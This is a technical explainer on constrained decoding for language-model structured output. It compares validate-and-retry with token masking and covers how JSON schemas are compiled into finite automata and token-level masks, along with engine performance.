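| 1% | 0.750 |
| 10% | 0.932 |
| 25% or more | 1 |

The last limit costs nothing in the long run because 00 already makes up a quarter of all pairs in random data.

Building an encoder is harder, because a finite automaton usually can't enforce a frequency limit exactly. It would have to keep count over sequences of any length. The encoder in the 2014 paper is designed for random input and fails on some inputs, with a probability that approaches zero as the blocks get longer. In *Encoding Semiconstrained Systems* (2016), Elishco and colleagues looked for encoders that work on every input. They proved that if such an encoder looks only a bounded distance back and ahead, a finite graph describes all its output. The designer is then using a hard rule again, though a looser one. For example, the encoder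 can use a list of blocks that each stay slightly below the frequency limit, and join them in any order.

Frequency limits make sense when each occurrence does a little damage, as with interference between neighbouring memory cells. They are less suitable inside a JSON document, because one missing brace can make the whole text unreadable. They do apply across documents, since a service may be able to tolerate some failed requests.

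### What retrying guarantees

The simplest way to get a format from a language model is to ask for it in the prompt, or fine-tune the model on examples, and use the output without checking it. A developer can add a validator, a program that parses each output and compares it with the schema, and run the model again if the output fails. Masking, the usual method of constrained decoding, instead gives probability zero at every generation step to tokens that would break the format.

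Validate-and-retry also never releases an invalid output if the validator is correct. It therefore meets the definition of a format guarantee, but that definition doesn't require the system to release any output. Retrying can't guarantee a valid output, and if every attempt fails, the caller gets an error. Masking can come closer to guaranteeing one if it also ensures that the output finishes within the token limit. Retrying has the advantage of preserving the model's relative probabilities among valid outputs, which masking can distort.

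If each attempt is valid with probability v, independently of the others, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − v)ⁿ. At 95% validity, three attempts all fail 1.25 times in 10,000, and retrying raises the average number of attempts per request by only about 5%. A service with a million requests a day would return about 125 errors a day with up to three attempts per request, and about one every three days with up to five.

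However, attempts at the same request share a prompt, and some prompts are much harder than others. If f is the failure rate on a given prompt, the chance that three attempts all fail is the average of f³ over all prompts, which can be far greater than the cube of the average f. In each row below, a single attempt fails 5% of the time on average across prompts.

| How the failures are distributed | Requests where three attempts all fail |
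|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 5% of the time | 1.25 in 10,000 |
| 1% of prompts always fail, the rest about 4% of the time | 101 in 10,000 |
| 5% of prompts always fail, the rest never | 500 in 10,000 |

Some models fail systematically. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave models school arithmetic problems with a short instruction to answer in JSON. Google's Gemma 2 9B put all 1,319 of its answers between markers for displaying code, so the parser rejected every one, although 88% were correct. OpenAI's GPT-4o did the same. Repeating the same prompt would have been useless, especially with the study's greedy decoding. Changing the prompt or using a program to strip the markers would have been more useful.

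This is also where the comparison with scrambling fails. A scrambler's random starting value makes a bad pattern about equally unlikely whatever packet the attacker sends. A language model's random draws don't protect it in this way, because the prompt affects the probabilities. An attacker who finds a prompt that makes invalid output almost certain can make every retry fail, though the validator will still block the output.

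### What a failure-free test can show

A developer can test the retry loop as a whole, which takes shared causes of failure into account. Suppose n random test requests all succeed. If the true failure rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 0.1%. Confirming the 1.25 in 10,000 from the calculation above would take about 24,000 such tests, and a bound of one in a million would take about three million. The bound covers only requests like those tested. RFC 1619 equipment, for example, could have carried ordinary traffic for years without anyone noticing the problem.

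### How often recent models get the format right

Without masking, validity varies widely between models. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested six models with public weights on reasoning problems in four formats, including JSON and XML. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models with the schema in the prompt, and each produced acceptable JSON more than 84% of the time. It also tested three commercial models on 115 cases based on audio recordings, with and without the provider's schema enforcement.

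| Model | Task | Valid without enforcement | Valid with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | four formats | 36.1% | 86.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | four formats | 39.3% | 91.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | four formats | 40.1% | 91.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | four formats | 64.6% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | four formats | 76.4% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | four formats | 77.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | JSON, audio | 77.3% | 86.9% |
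| Gemini 2.5 Flash | JSON, audio | 86.0% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | JSON, audio | 86.9% | 80.8% |

Size alone doesn't determine how well a model does, since Qwen3 8B did better than OLMo 3.1, which has four times as many parameters. At the six open models' average success rate of 55.7%, three independent attempts would all fail almost 9% of the time.

No model reached 100%, even with enforcement. *The Format Tax* describes masked output as valid by construction, but its measured average was 92.2%. Outputs cut off by the token limit may account for some of the difference. GPT-5.4's result fell with enforcement, but by only about seven cases, which could be chance.

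Fine-tuning can also make a model follow a schema at a high rate. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset for extracting information from web pages, includes tests in which a fine-tuned model followed the schema in about 92% of 2,761 cases without masking. GPT-5.6 reached 98.8%, but apparently with its provider's schema mode switched on. Such modes can reject complex schemas. In the same tests, among calls where the provider either accepted or rejected the schema, the share of rejections rose from 4.5% for the simplest group to 91% for the most complex. A developer whose schema is rejected has to simplify it, run a different constraint engine or go back to validating and retrying.

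### When a better prompt beats a mask

Galeone and colleagues also tested whether a better prompt could replace masking. Their system, AloLab, runs a model on sample problems and uses a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rewrite the prompt based on the failures. After three rounds, it keeps the prompt that scores best on separate validation problems. The table shows how often the output was both correct and valid on the arithmetic problems.

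| Model | Short JSON prompt | Mask, no prompt | Mask and short prompt | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 52.5% | 19.6% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 15.3% | 22.9% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 32.8% | 46.9% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | not tested | not tested | 95.2% |

Masking took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as running the model without instructions, while the optimized prompts took about the same time or less. For Gemma, the main improvement was an instruction not to use the code markers. Finding the prompts took 5,000 to 10,000 model calls for five runs on one task, but the developer has to do this only once.

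The comparison puts masking at a disadvantage because the masked models got no instructions about the format, and it did not include a mask combined with an optimized prompt. The slowdown also depends on the constraint engine, and the models date from 2024. Still, the study shows that a mask is a poor substitute for telling the model what to write.

An optimized prompt comes with a record of how well it did in tests, and the optimization itself can fail. In one Qwen run, the rewritten prompts almost entirely stopped producing valid JSON, and the final result was no better than the short prompt's. When a weaker model rewrote the prompts for Llama, three of five runs ended with fewer than half the outputs both correct and valid. On harder mathematics problems, one improved prompt raised the share of Llama's outputs that were valid from 47% to 78%, which is still too low for a program to rely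 on without a validator.

### Choosing between them

Validating and retrying is often sufficient if a caller can wait a little longer or handle an occasional error. It works without access to the model's token probabilities, and it can enforce conditions that are easy to check but hard to write as an automaton, such as whether the items on an invoice add up to the total. If each attempt is independently valid with probability v, retrying takes 1/v attempts on average, so it is faster than a mask that slows the model by a factor s whenever v is greater than 1/s. For the smallest slowdown that Galeone and colleagues measured, a factor of 3.6, retrying is faster on average if more than about 28% of outputs are valid.

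The case for a mask is stronger in these situations:

- The model often gets the format wrong, or the same prompts fail again and again.
- The caller has a strict deadline, so there is no time for a second attempt.
- The service handles so many requests that nobody can test for an acceptably low failure rate.
- Outsiders control part of the prompt and could cause failures on purpose.

Neither method helps when an output is correctly formatted but its content is wrong. In tests of small models, *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that retries repaired invalid JSON but did not correct wrong answers that were already valid JSON.

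Developers can also combine the methods, much as 64b/66b combines scrambling with a hard limit on run length. A clear prompt makes valid output likely, and a mask removes most of the remaining format errors. A validator then catches incomplete outputs and faults in the constraint engine. If the validator rejects an output, the next attempt should change something, such as the prompt or the token limit. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the system should return an explicit error to the caller.

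## Writing an output format as a finite-state rule

A mask can enforce a rule only if a program can check it step by step as the text grows, so the developer has to turn a request such as "JSON with these fields" into something like the automaton for the (1,3) rule. The difficulty depends on how much of the earlier text affects what may come next.

### From forbidden patterns to grammars

The simplest rules are finite lists of forbidden patterns. Under the (1,3) rule, for example, the last three symbols are enough to decide whether the next one is legal.

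In other regular languages, like the balance rules used in recording, whether a symbol is legal can depend on symbols much further back. If the number of 1s must stay within three of the number of 0s at every point, an automaton needs only seven states, one for each difference (1s minus 0s) from −3 to 3, but no fixed number of recent symbols is enough to determine whether the next one is legal. After a long stretch of 010101...01, another 1 is legal if the difference was 0 when the stretch began, but illegal if it was 3.

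Context-free grammars can also describe nesting, because their definitions can refer to themselves. For example, a value can be defined as a list of values. Checking such text requires a stack, which is a list that gains an entry at each opening bracket and loses its latest entry at each closing bracket.

| Level | What the checker has to store | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finite list of forbidden patterns | A fixed number of recent symbols | (d,k) rules |
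| Regular language | One of finitely many states | Limited imbalance, dates, enumerated values, flat JSON objects |
| Context-free grammar | A stack of any height | JSON objects that can contain objects of the same kind |

Dates form a regular language because there are finitely many of them, 3,652,425 for the years 0000 to 9999. The automaton can use the same states for many dates, because after the year it only has to distinguish leap years from other years, and after the month it only needs the number of days in that month.

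An enumerated field, which must contain one value from a fixed list, is also finite. The list can be long: Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) give an example with 74,719 medical codes in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*. They build a trie, a tree in which values share their common beginnings. For medical_billing, medical_coding and medical_records, the trie has 29 states. Merging common endings, such as the "ing" of the first two values, reduces it to 24, so the trie is not the smallest possible automaton, although they describe it that way.

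A flat JSON object contains only simple values, such as text and numbers. If its field names are known, the format is regular even when the text has no maximum length, because a loop in the automaton can match text of any length.

### The bracket example

A very small format, an opening bracket followed by one or more digits and a closing bracket, is enough to show most of what follows. As a regular expression it is `\[\d+\]`, where `\d` stands for any digit, `+` means "one or more", and the backslashes before the brackets mark them as ordinary characters.

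| State | Text so far | After an opening bracket | After a digit | After a closing bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (start) | nothing | q1 | not allowed | not allowed |
| q1 | opening bracket | not allowed | q2 | not allowed |
| q2 | bracket and at least one digit | not allowed | q2 | q3 |
| q3 (accepting) | complete output | not allowed | not allowed | not allowed |

The text `[407]` passes through q1, q2, q2 and q2 and ends in q3. An empty pair of brackets fails because q1 requires a digit. The format also accepts `[007]`, which is not valid JSON because JSON numbers can't have leading zeros. Excluding it would take one more state, for a number that starts with 0 and must end after that digit.

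*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its method with an automaton for a JSON object that has a single integer field, x. The automaton has fixed text at the start, a loop for the digits and a fixed ending.

### Why a cut-off format is broken

Any piece cut from a legal (1,3) sequence is also legal. The same is true for every list of forbidden patterns, because if a string contains no forbidden pattern, neither does any part of it. So no such list can define the bracket format. A list that permits `[407]` also permits `[407`, which lacks the closing bracket.

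The level in the first table doesn't explain this difference. Forbidden patterns can't express the balance rule, but its sequences also remain valid when cut. A short list of permitted words is one of the simplest regular languages, yet cutting a word usually produces something that isn't on the list. Every live state in the automaton for a run-length or balance rule can be accepting, while a format has live states in which the text is unfinished. In the bracket example, these are q0, q1 and q2.

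Coding theorists often assume the disk's situation in their definitions. *Maximum Entropy Rate of Markov Sources for Systems With Non-regular Constraints* (Böcherer, da Rocha and colleagues, 2008) represents the legal sequences as a tree in which every path from the root is legal wherever it ends at a node, and every path can be extended. Under these assumptions, the paper proves that the highest information rate of a random source equals the rule's capacity, even if no finite automaton can express the rule. The proof doesn't provide a way to construct such a source.

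A JSON object ends only when its opening brace is matched, so an object cut short is invalid and the error is easy to detect. Truncation is harder to detect in a bare number, because 1500 cut after three digits is 150, which is a valid number with the wrong value.

### Safety and liveness

In 1977 Leslie Lamport introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" for requirements on computer programs, and they also describe this difference. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs at a definite point, and nothing later can undo it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite beginning can violate it, because the good thing could still happen later.

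A (d,k) rule is a pure safety property. An output format combines both kinds:

- The text never reaches a dead state, and generation never ends in a state that isn't accepting (safety).
- Generation eventually ends (liveness).

We still need the second requirement even if we add an end-of-text symbol. We can forbid that symbol right after a digit, so the bracketed number can't stop too early. But a model could write digits forever without producing a forbidden pattern, and its output would never be usable.

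Much of the work on constrained decoding focuses on the safety part. In *Lookahead-Then-Verify*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call a constraint reliable if every partial output it allows can still become a valid one. They leave the maximum output length out of this definition, as they note most earlier work did. Dang and colleagues point out that a model writing JSON can then keep opening braces, because enough closing braces could still follow each one. If generation reaches a length limit before the braces are closed, the output is invalid.

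Available space can also matter in the middle of a text. Zhang and colleagues study diffusion language models, which can fill in later positions before earlier ones. Suppose such a model has written "for (" in a C program and proposes a closing parenthesis two positions later. The one free position between them is too small for the two semicolons that a C for statement needs, which are usually two tokens. An earlier method accepted the proposal because it treated the gap as if it could be any length.

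### How a length limit makes completion checkable

A fixed limit of n symbols changes the requirement "finishes eventually" to "finishes within n symbols". This is a safety property, because any output that violates it does so at a definite point. An automaton can enforce it by pairing each of its states with a count of the symbols used so far. The number of pairs is finite because the automaton has finitely many states and the count stops at n.

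Suppose the bracketed number can have at most five characters, including the brackets. That leaves room for one to three digits, so the rule becomes `\[\d{1,3}\]`. State q2 splits into three states, for one, two and three digits. After the third digit, only the closing bracket is allowed. The new automaton has six live states and no loop.

Without loops, staying in live states guarantees completion, because every step leads closer to the end and every live state that isn't accepting has a transition to another live state. The 1,110 strings that this automaton accepts are exactly the bracketed numbers that fit within the length limit. Real limits count tokens instead of characters, so the calculation is different, but the same principle applies.

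### Compiling a small JSON schema

Consider a schema for an object with a required text field "name" and an optional integer field "age". docs.rs' *outlines-core 0.2.14* contains the source code of a library that turns such schemas into regular expressions. Leaving out whitespace for now, its approach gives this pattern:

```
\{"name":STRING(,"age":INTEGER)?\}
```

STRING and INTEGER stand for longer patterns, and the question mark makes the part in parentheses optional. The comma is inside the parentheses because JSON doesn't allow a comma after the last field.

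The corresponding automaton has 23 live states.

| Part of the output | States |
|---|---|
| Start, then the fixed text `{"name":` | 9 |
| Inside the text value, including one state after a backslash | 2 |
| After the closing quotation mark | 1 |
| The fixed text `,"age":` | 7 |
| Inside the integer (after a minus sign, after 0, after other digits) | 3 |
| After the closing brace (accepting) | 1 |

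**String escapes.** A quotation mark normally ends the text value, but after a backslash it is part of the value. The automaton therefore needs a separate state after a backslash. The library permits eight characters there, such as n for a new line. It doesn't permit JSON's other type of escape, the letter u followed by four hexadecimal digits, which would take four more states.

By default, the library permits one optional space at each of eight places in this object, which raises the total to 31 states. Permitting any number of spaces would bring the total back to 23, because it only requires loops on existing states, but the model could then write spaces forever. An older version of another constraint engine, documented in docs.rs' *llguidance 0.7.7*, lets the developer choose between no whitespace, runs of any length and a custom pattern.

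**Number ranges.** Limiting the age to 0 to 120 takes four states inside the integer instead of three. After a 1, the number can end or continue with any digit. After 10, 11 or a single digit from 2 to 9, it can end or take any one more digit. After 12, it can end or take a 0. The fourth state is for numbers that can't continue. The outlines-core documentation lists limits on the number of digits but not on the value, and a limit of three digits would permit everything from −999 to 999. More recent code, in *llguidance 1.5.0* on docs.rs, has separate functions for building integer and decimal range patterns.

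**Optional fields.** The pattern above is simple because the required field comes first. If every field is optional, a field needs a comma before it only when another field came earlier. To handle this, the library lists a separate case for each field that could be written last, so three optional fields take six copies of field patterns, and 20 would take 210.

A JSON Schema doesn't set the order of fields, but the library accepts only the order in which the schema lists them. With that restriction, the automaton grows slowly with the number of fields. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (Asadulaev, 2026) reports 104 states for a schema with five fields and 1,970 for a form with 96.

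### Where states multiply

If the fields can come in any order, the automaton has to track which ones are complete. Each set of completed fields needs its own state because each leaves a different set of fields to write. The table counts only the states between fields.

| Required fields | States between fields, fixed order | States between fields, any order | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
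| 5 | 6 | 32 | 120 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 |

A regular expression that simply lists the orders would be far larger than the automaton.

Length limits also multiply states, because the automaton has to count characters. The inside of a text value needs two states without a limit and 401 with a limit of 200 characters. If a value must satisfy two rules, the usual construction runs both automata side by side and needs a state for each reachable pair of states, so two automata with 100 states each can require up to 10,000.

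The number of states is one reason services reject complex schemas. AI SDK Provider for Gemini CLI's *Known limitations* quotes an error from Google's Gemini service that the constraint "has too many states for serving". Developers can often keep the number of states down by fixing the key order or removing length limits, and they can check lengths afterwards instead.

### When the compiled rule differs from the schema

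A compiled rule that is narrower than the schema excludes some valid ways of writing the answer but allows no invalid output. If the rule accepts something the schema forbids, the model can produce invalid output even with a perfect mask. The tests on docs.rs include both cases.

| Schema feature | What the compiled pattern does | Can the output be invalid? |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers with exponents | Accepts 1.3e+9 but not 1.3e9, although both are valid JSON | No |
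| A required field without a definition | Leaves the field out | Yes |
| A minimum of three digits | Still accepts 0 | Yes |
| "allOf", which requires a value to meet several schemas at once | Joins the patterns end to end | Yes |

The case in the last row can even produce invalid JSON. When one schema requires text and the other an integer, no value can satisfy both, so the compiler should report an error. Instead, the library produces a pattern that matches `"a"1`. The library's own test lists this pattern as the expected result, so passing the test suite doesn't show that the translation is correct.

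### What a finite automaton cannot express

No finite automaton can check brackets nested to arbitrary depth, because it would need a separate state for each of infinitely many depths. After five opening brackets the text needs five closing brackets, and after six it needs six. If both beginnings led to the same state, the automaton would treat them identically from then on and would accept the wrong number of closing brackets for one of them.

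The same argument applies to a rule that two text fields of unlimited length must be equal, because the automaton would need a separate state for every possible value of the first field. A rule that a six-digit code must appear twice is regular, but the automaton would need a million states to store the first copy. Adding a stack doesn't solve the unlimited case, because context-free grammars can't require an exact repetition of arbitrary text either.

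The automaton also cannot check whether the output is true, because it reads only the text. `{"in_stock":true}` is the same text whether or not the item is in stock.

Engineers have three main ways around these limits:

- **A depth limit** makes nesting finite, but the automaton can still be enormous. If each level can be either an object or an array, up to 2ᴰ⁺¹ − 1 combinations of open brackets are possible at a maximum depth of D. That is 15 for a depth of 3 and about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ for a depth of 64.
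- **A stack** stores only the brackets that are open at the moment. Asadulaev's engine combines an automaton with a stack of 64 entries, and stops with an error if the model has no permitted token left. The constraint engine XGrammar also used a stack-based parser with a depth limit. After version 0.1.21, according to XGrammar's *Runtime Safeguards*, it switched to an Earley parser, a general method for context-free grammars, which doesn't have this limit.
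- **A later check** by a validator can compare two fields or look up a fact in a database.

Limiting the size of lists does not remove the need for a depth limit. As dottxt's *Recursion* points out, a maximum number of children per node limits how wide a tree gets at each level, but the tree can still keep getting deeper.

### How recursion can disappear without an error

Some libraries turn recursive schemas into regular expressions anyway by copying the definition a fixed number of times. Asadulaev reports that the regular-expression library his engine uses unrolls three levels of recursion and then silently drops the recursive field. He doesn't name the library. The tests for outlines-core show the same behaviour with its default limit of three levels.

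One test uses a family tree in which each person has a name and an optional list of children. The pattern accepts a tree with five generations, but people in the fifth can't have a "children" field, not even an empty list. The schema permits deeper trees, but the compiler returns this pattern without an error.

Because the "children" field is optional, every output still matches the schema, and a validator will accept it even if data is missing. Suppose a model is copying an organisation chart with seven levels of staff. The mask doesn't let it write the "children" field for anyone on the fifth level, so the model may leave out everyone below.

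If the recursive field is required, the output can be invalid too. Another test has five types of object, each of which must contain the next, and the fifth must contain the first, so no finite text can satisfy the schema. The library still returns a pattern, but it leaves out the fifth type, and every output that matches it violates the schema. A tree whose nodes must all have a list of children, even an empty one, would have a similar problem at its deepest level.

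Developers can raise the limit, but according to the documentation, the expression grows exponentially with recursion. Rejecting the schema is safer than shortening it. In the forum thread *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a developer who sent Gemini a deeply nested schema got an error for exceeding the maximum nesting depth. If a library may drop fields, developers can test whether the compiled pattern accepts a sample output as deep as their real data.

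## Translating the rule from characters to the model's tokens

The automaton for a format reads one character at a time, but a language model generates whole tokens, and a token can begin in one part of the format and end in another. Koo and colleagues point to a token in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma models that contains a full stop, a quotation mark and a closing parenthesis. In a program, this token can end a sentence, a text value and a function call at once. To build a mask, a constraint engine has to determine which tokens fit in each state and which state each token leads to.

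The MFM code posed a simpler version of this problem because its designer could group the symbols into pairs that suited the rule. A language model's tokens, however, vary in length and don't follow the format.

### The bracket format with eight tokens

We return to the bracketed number `\[\d+\]`, now with a vocabulary of the eight tokens `[`, `]`, `7`, `77`, `[7`, `7]`, `]]` and `a`. To test a token in a given state, we start the automaton in that state and run it on the token's characters one by one. If every character has a transition, the token fits, and the state reached after the last character is the next state.

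| State | Text so far | Tokens that fit and the states they lead to |
|---|---|---|
| q0 (start) | nothing | `[` to q1, `[7` to q2 |
| q1 | opening bracket | `7` to q2, `77` to q2, `7]` to q3 |
| q2 | bracket and at least one digit | `7` to q2, `77` to q2, `]` to q3, `7]` to q3 |
| q3 (accepting) | complete output | only the end-of-text token |

The token `]]` never fits, because its first bracket completes the output and the second has no transition.

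The model can now write the same text in several ways. It can write `[7]` as `[` `7` `]`, as `[` `7]` or as `[7` `]`. There are five ways to write `[77]`, and 233 ways to write a bracketed number made of ten 7s. With each added digit, the new count is the sum of the previous two, so the number of tokenizations grows by a factor of about 1.6 per digit.

### Spelling out tokens with a transducer

Checking tokens by hand is impractical for a vocabulary of 100,000 or more. Koo and colleagues automate this check with a finite-state transducer, an automaton that also writes output as it changes state. Their transducer reads each token and writes its characters.

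The transducer has a central state, the root, and one loop for every token. The loop for `7]` first goes to an intermediate state, writing a 7 without reading anything. It then returns to the root, writing the closing bracket and reading the token `7]`. Tokens that begin with the same characters can share the first steps of their loops, as `77` and `7]` do here. With this sharing, the transducer for the eight tokens has four states.

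The next step, composition, feeds the transducer's output into the format's automaton. Each state of the combined machine pairs a transducer state with an automaton state, and the transducer can write a character only if the automaton can read it. From q2, the loop for `7]` succeeds because the 7 keeps the automaton in q2 and the bracket takes it to q3 as the transducer returns to the root. The loop for `]]` fails from q2 because the first bracket takes the automaton to q3, where it can't read another character.

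Some steps of the combined machine still read no token. Determinization removes them and leaves a single step for each token. For the bracket format, the result is the automaton in the table above, with four states and nine transitions.

The main theorem states that this token automaton accepts a sequence of tokens if and only if the text they spell matches the format. The proof has two parts:

- Any path through the transducer that starts and ends at the root consists of complete loops. Each loop reads one token and writes its characters in order, so the transducer always writes the text of the tokens it has read.
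- By the definition of composition, the combined machine accepts a token sequence exactly when the format's automaton accepts the text that the transducer writes for it.

The theorem is about strings and does not involve probabilities, so it holds for every model that uses the vocabulary, whatever its weights. Proving that masked sampling produces only valid text takes a further argument, which also has to deal with the token limit.

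Determinization can take exponential time in general. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (Cognetta and Okazaki, 2025) builds the transducer in the other direction, from characters to tokens, and shows that determinization is unnecessary if the format's automaton is already deterministic and as small as possible. Each token is a fixed string, so from any given state of such an automaton it can lead to at most one state.

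Because every step is a standard operation on automata, Koo and colleagues could use an existing, highly optimized library. In 2024, their system compiled a JSON schema in a few milliseconds, while the version of Outlines they tested took tens of seconds. They also tested two Gemma models on difficult science questions, where constraining the output raised the share of responses in the required format from 9% to 100% for the smaller model and from 65% to 100% for the larger one.

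The theorem extends to context-free grammars, where a token that crosses several boundaries adds or removes several stack entries in one step. However, some automata with a stack have no deterministic equivalent. If a grammar's automaton is one of these, the system reports an error, and whoever wrote the grammar has to revise it.

### When the stack decides which tokens fit

Suppose brackets can nest, so `[[7]]` is also valid. After a digit, the tokens `7`, `77`, `]` and `7]` are always allowed, while `[`, `[7` and `a` never are. Only `]]` depends on the stack of open brackets, because it needs at least two to close.

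Before generation starts, the engine XGrammar finds the tokens whose validity doesn't depend on the stack at each position in the grammar. It stores them in a compressed list and checks only the other tokens during generation. Asadulaev proves that a token's effect depends only on the stack entries it removes. With his recursive JSON schemas, only 7 to 12 tokens in a vocabulary of 248,320 needed to be checked against the stack.

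Programming languages are harder because whether a token fits may depend on entries deep in the stack. Most engines then run the parser many times per step, and in the worst case the work grows with the size of the vocabulary. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, do this work in advance. For each token, they build a finite automaton that reads the stack and accepts it if the token fits. For `]]`, the automaton only needs to check for two open brackets. They then merge these automata into one that sorts stacks into finitely many classes, each with a precomputed mask.

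During generation, the engine reads the stack once per step and looks up the mask. Li and colleagues found that this method produced masks up to 700 times faster than earlier methods for programming languages and up to 30 times faster for JSON. Preparation can take a long time for complex grammars, so they recommend sharing the results between users.

*Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) instead shrinks the set of tokens the engine has to search. This made constrained decoding up to 75 times faster for batches of requests and reduced the overhead on the hardest grammars to a factor of about 1.2 to 2.

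Parsing a programming language usually takes two stages. A lexer groups characters into units such as names, numbers and operators, and a parser checks the order of those units. A language model's token can contain several units or only part of one. In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) connect the transducer of Koo and colleagues to a lexer. For each lexer state and token, they store the sequences of units that could result. Their preparation stage was 17.7 times faster on average than that of comparable tools, and computing a mask took 5 to 32 milliseconds.

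They also found errors in published engines. Some masked tokens that they should have allowed, and some never finished preparing simple grammars. The SynCode engine has a more serious problem for a format guarantee. According to Li and colleagues, it saves time by checking only the first two units in each token, so it lets some invalid tokens through. The composition theorem doesn't cover this shortcut.

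### Memory and speed in 2026

For formats that can be checked without a stack, the simplest design is a table with an entry for every combination of state and token, as in Outlines. Each entry gives the next state or marks the token as invalid. Looking up a mask is quick, but the table can be very large. Asadulaev's schema with five fields has 104 states, so with 248,320 tokens and three bytes per entry, its table takes up about 77 MB.

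The engine llguidance avoids the table by computing each mask only when generation reaches that state. It can store the vocabulary as a prefix tree, in which tokens that start with the same characters share a path. If a closing bracket can't come next, the engine skips `]`, `]]` and every other token that starts with that bracket. This takes little memory per format, but the CPU has to compute a mask at every step.

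Asadulaev recomputes masks on the graphics processor that runs the model. Parallel threads, one per token, run each token's bytes through the automaton. The program has to store only the automaton, at 512 bytes per state, and one copy of the vocabulary. He measured the memory for several formats on a laptop.

| Format | States | Complete table | llguidance | Recomputed on the graphics processor |
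|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five fields | 104 | 77 MB | under 0.5 MB | 0.05 MB |
| Typed tool calls | 1,106 | 824 MB | did not compile | 0.57 MB |
| Form with 96 fields | 1,970 | 1.5 GB | under 0.5 MB | 1.0 MB |
| Sixteen formats together | various | 7.2 GB | 4.7 MB | 4.9 MB |
| Shared by all formats | – | – | 153 MB | 2.9 MB |

Table size matters when a server handles many formats. In one test with a 4-billion-parameter model, the server with complete tables crashed after handling 14 formats. With recomputation, the server handled all 16 and needed about 1 GB beyond the model.

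Xu and Bouyarmane compared the speed of three engines on enumerated fields, where the value must come from a finite list. Their own engine works out in advance which tokens fit at each point in the list, using an algorithm that searches for all the tokens in a single pass. It handles only finite lists, while the other two accept general grammars.

| Engine | Compilation, 10 to 10,000 values | Time per mask |
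|---|---|---|
| llguidance | 0.6 to 24 ms | 73 to 141 µs |
| XGrammar | 5 to 695 ms | 5.8 µs |
| Xu and Bouyarmane's engine | 30 to 40 ms | 0.65 µs |

For a single user, even the slowest of these masks would add at most 2% to the time of a model run, since the mask took 141 microseconds and a run took 7 to 15 milliseconds on Asadulaev's laptop. Recomputing a mask on the graphics processor took 7 to 18 microseconds. The greater benefit of moving the work there was that the graphics processor no longer had to wait for the main processor, and the time per model run fell from 9.8 to 8.3 milliseconds.

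Mask times add up on a busy server. If one processor thread computed masks for 256 requests in turn, at 141 microseconds each, every step would take an extra 36 milliseconds. With 256 requests in a batch, Xu and Bouyarmane's engine completed 219 requests per second, while XGrammar completed 7.5. Faster masks explain only part of this gap, because their engine also bypasses much of the server's usual process for constrained decoding.

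If they are correct, all these designs compute the same mask for the same rule, so the choice between them affects the computing resources needed but not the format guarantee.

### Why the split into tokens affects the answer

Most current models use byte-pair encoding to split text into tokens. The tokenizer starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins neighbouring pieces, following a ranked list of merges learned from training text. Suppose the list for the eight tokens is `7` with `7`, then `7` with `]`, then `[` with `7`, then `]` with `]`. The tokenizer splits `[7]` into `[` `7]`, and `[77]` into `[` `77` `]`. The split that the tokenizer itself produces for a text is called the canonical tokenization.

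Models learn from canonical tokenizations, so an unusual split produces a token sequence that rarely or never appeared in training. The text may look the same to a reader, but the model's later probabilities can change.

An engine can cause unusual splits by forbidding tokens that cross a boundary in the grammar. Koo and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that has to choose between two function calls, each with two possible tokenizations.

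| Function call | Tokens | Score | Crosses a boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `foo(123)` | `fo` `o(1` `2` `3)` | 0.4 | yes |
| `bar(456)` | `bar` `(` `456` `)` | 0.3 | no |
| `foo(123)` | `foo` `(` `123` `)` | 0.2 | no |
| `bar(456)` | `ba` `r(4` `5` `6)` | 0.1 | yes |

With all four available, `foo(123)` has a total score of 0.6 and is the better answer. If the engine forbids tokens that cross a boundary, `foo(123)` drops to 0.2 and `bar(456)` scores higher, at 0.3. Both calls are valid, so a format check would not detect the change. The grammar mode of Outlines had this restriction when Koo and colleagues wrote their paper.

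In *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024) use the term "bridge tokens" for tokens that cross such a boundary. They measured how excluding these tokens affected Mistral 7B's accuracy on school arithmetic problems with answers in JSON. The model solved 41.5% of the problems without a mask, 30.8% with a naive mask that excluded bridge tokens, and 41.8% with a mask that included them.

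The DOMINO engine works out in advance which whole or partial units each token could form, and stores these combinations in a tree. Suppose the model is writing an arithmetic expression and has reached `(12`. The token `+1` would finish the number, add a plus sign and start a new number, so it fits. The token `1(` would extend the number and then open a parenthesis. The tree includes this combination, but the parser removes it because an opening parenthesis can't follow a number.

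Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call a method minimally invasive if it intervenes only where necessary for a valid output. A minimally invasive mask has no effect when the model would have written a valid output anyway, because it allows every token that can still lead to a valid output, including all those the model would have chosen.

### Writing forced text without running the model

Many parts of a structured output can be written only one way. After the name in a JSON record, for example, the schema may require a comma and the field name "age". An engine can insert this text itself, which saves model runs. In Asadulaev's tests on six schemas, 31% of all tokens came from such forced text. But the engine then has to split the text into tokens, and it can do this badly.

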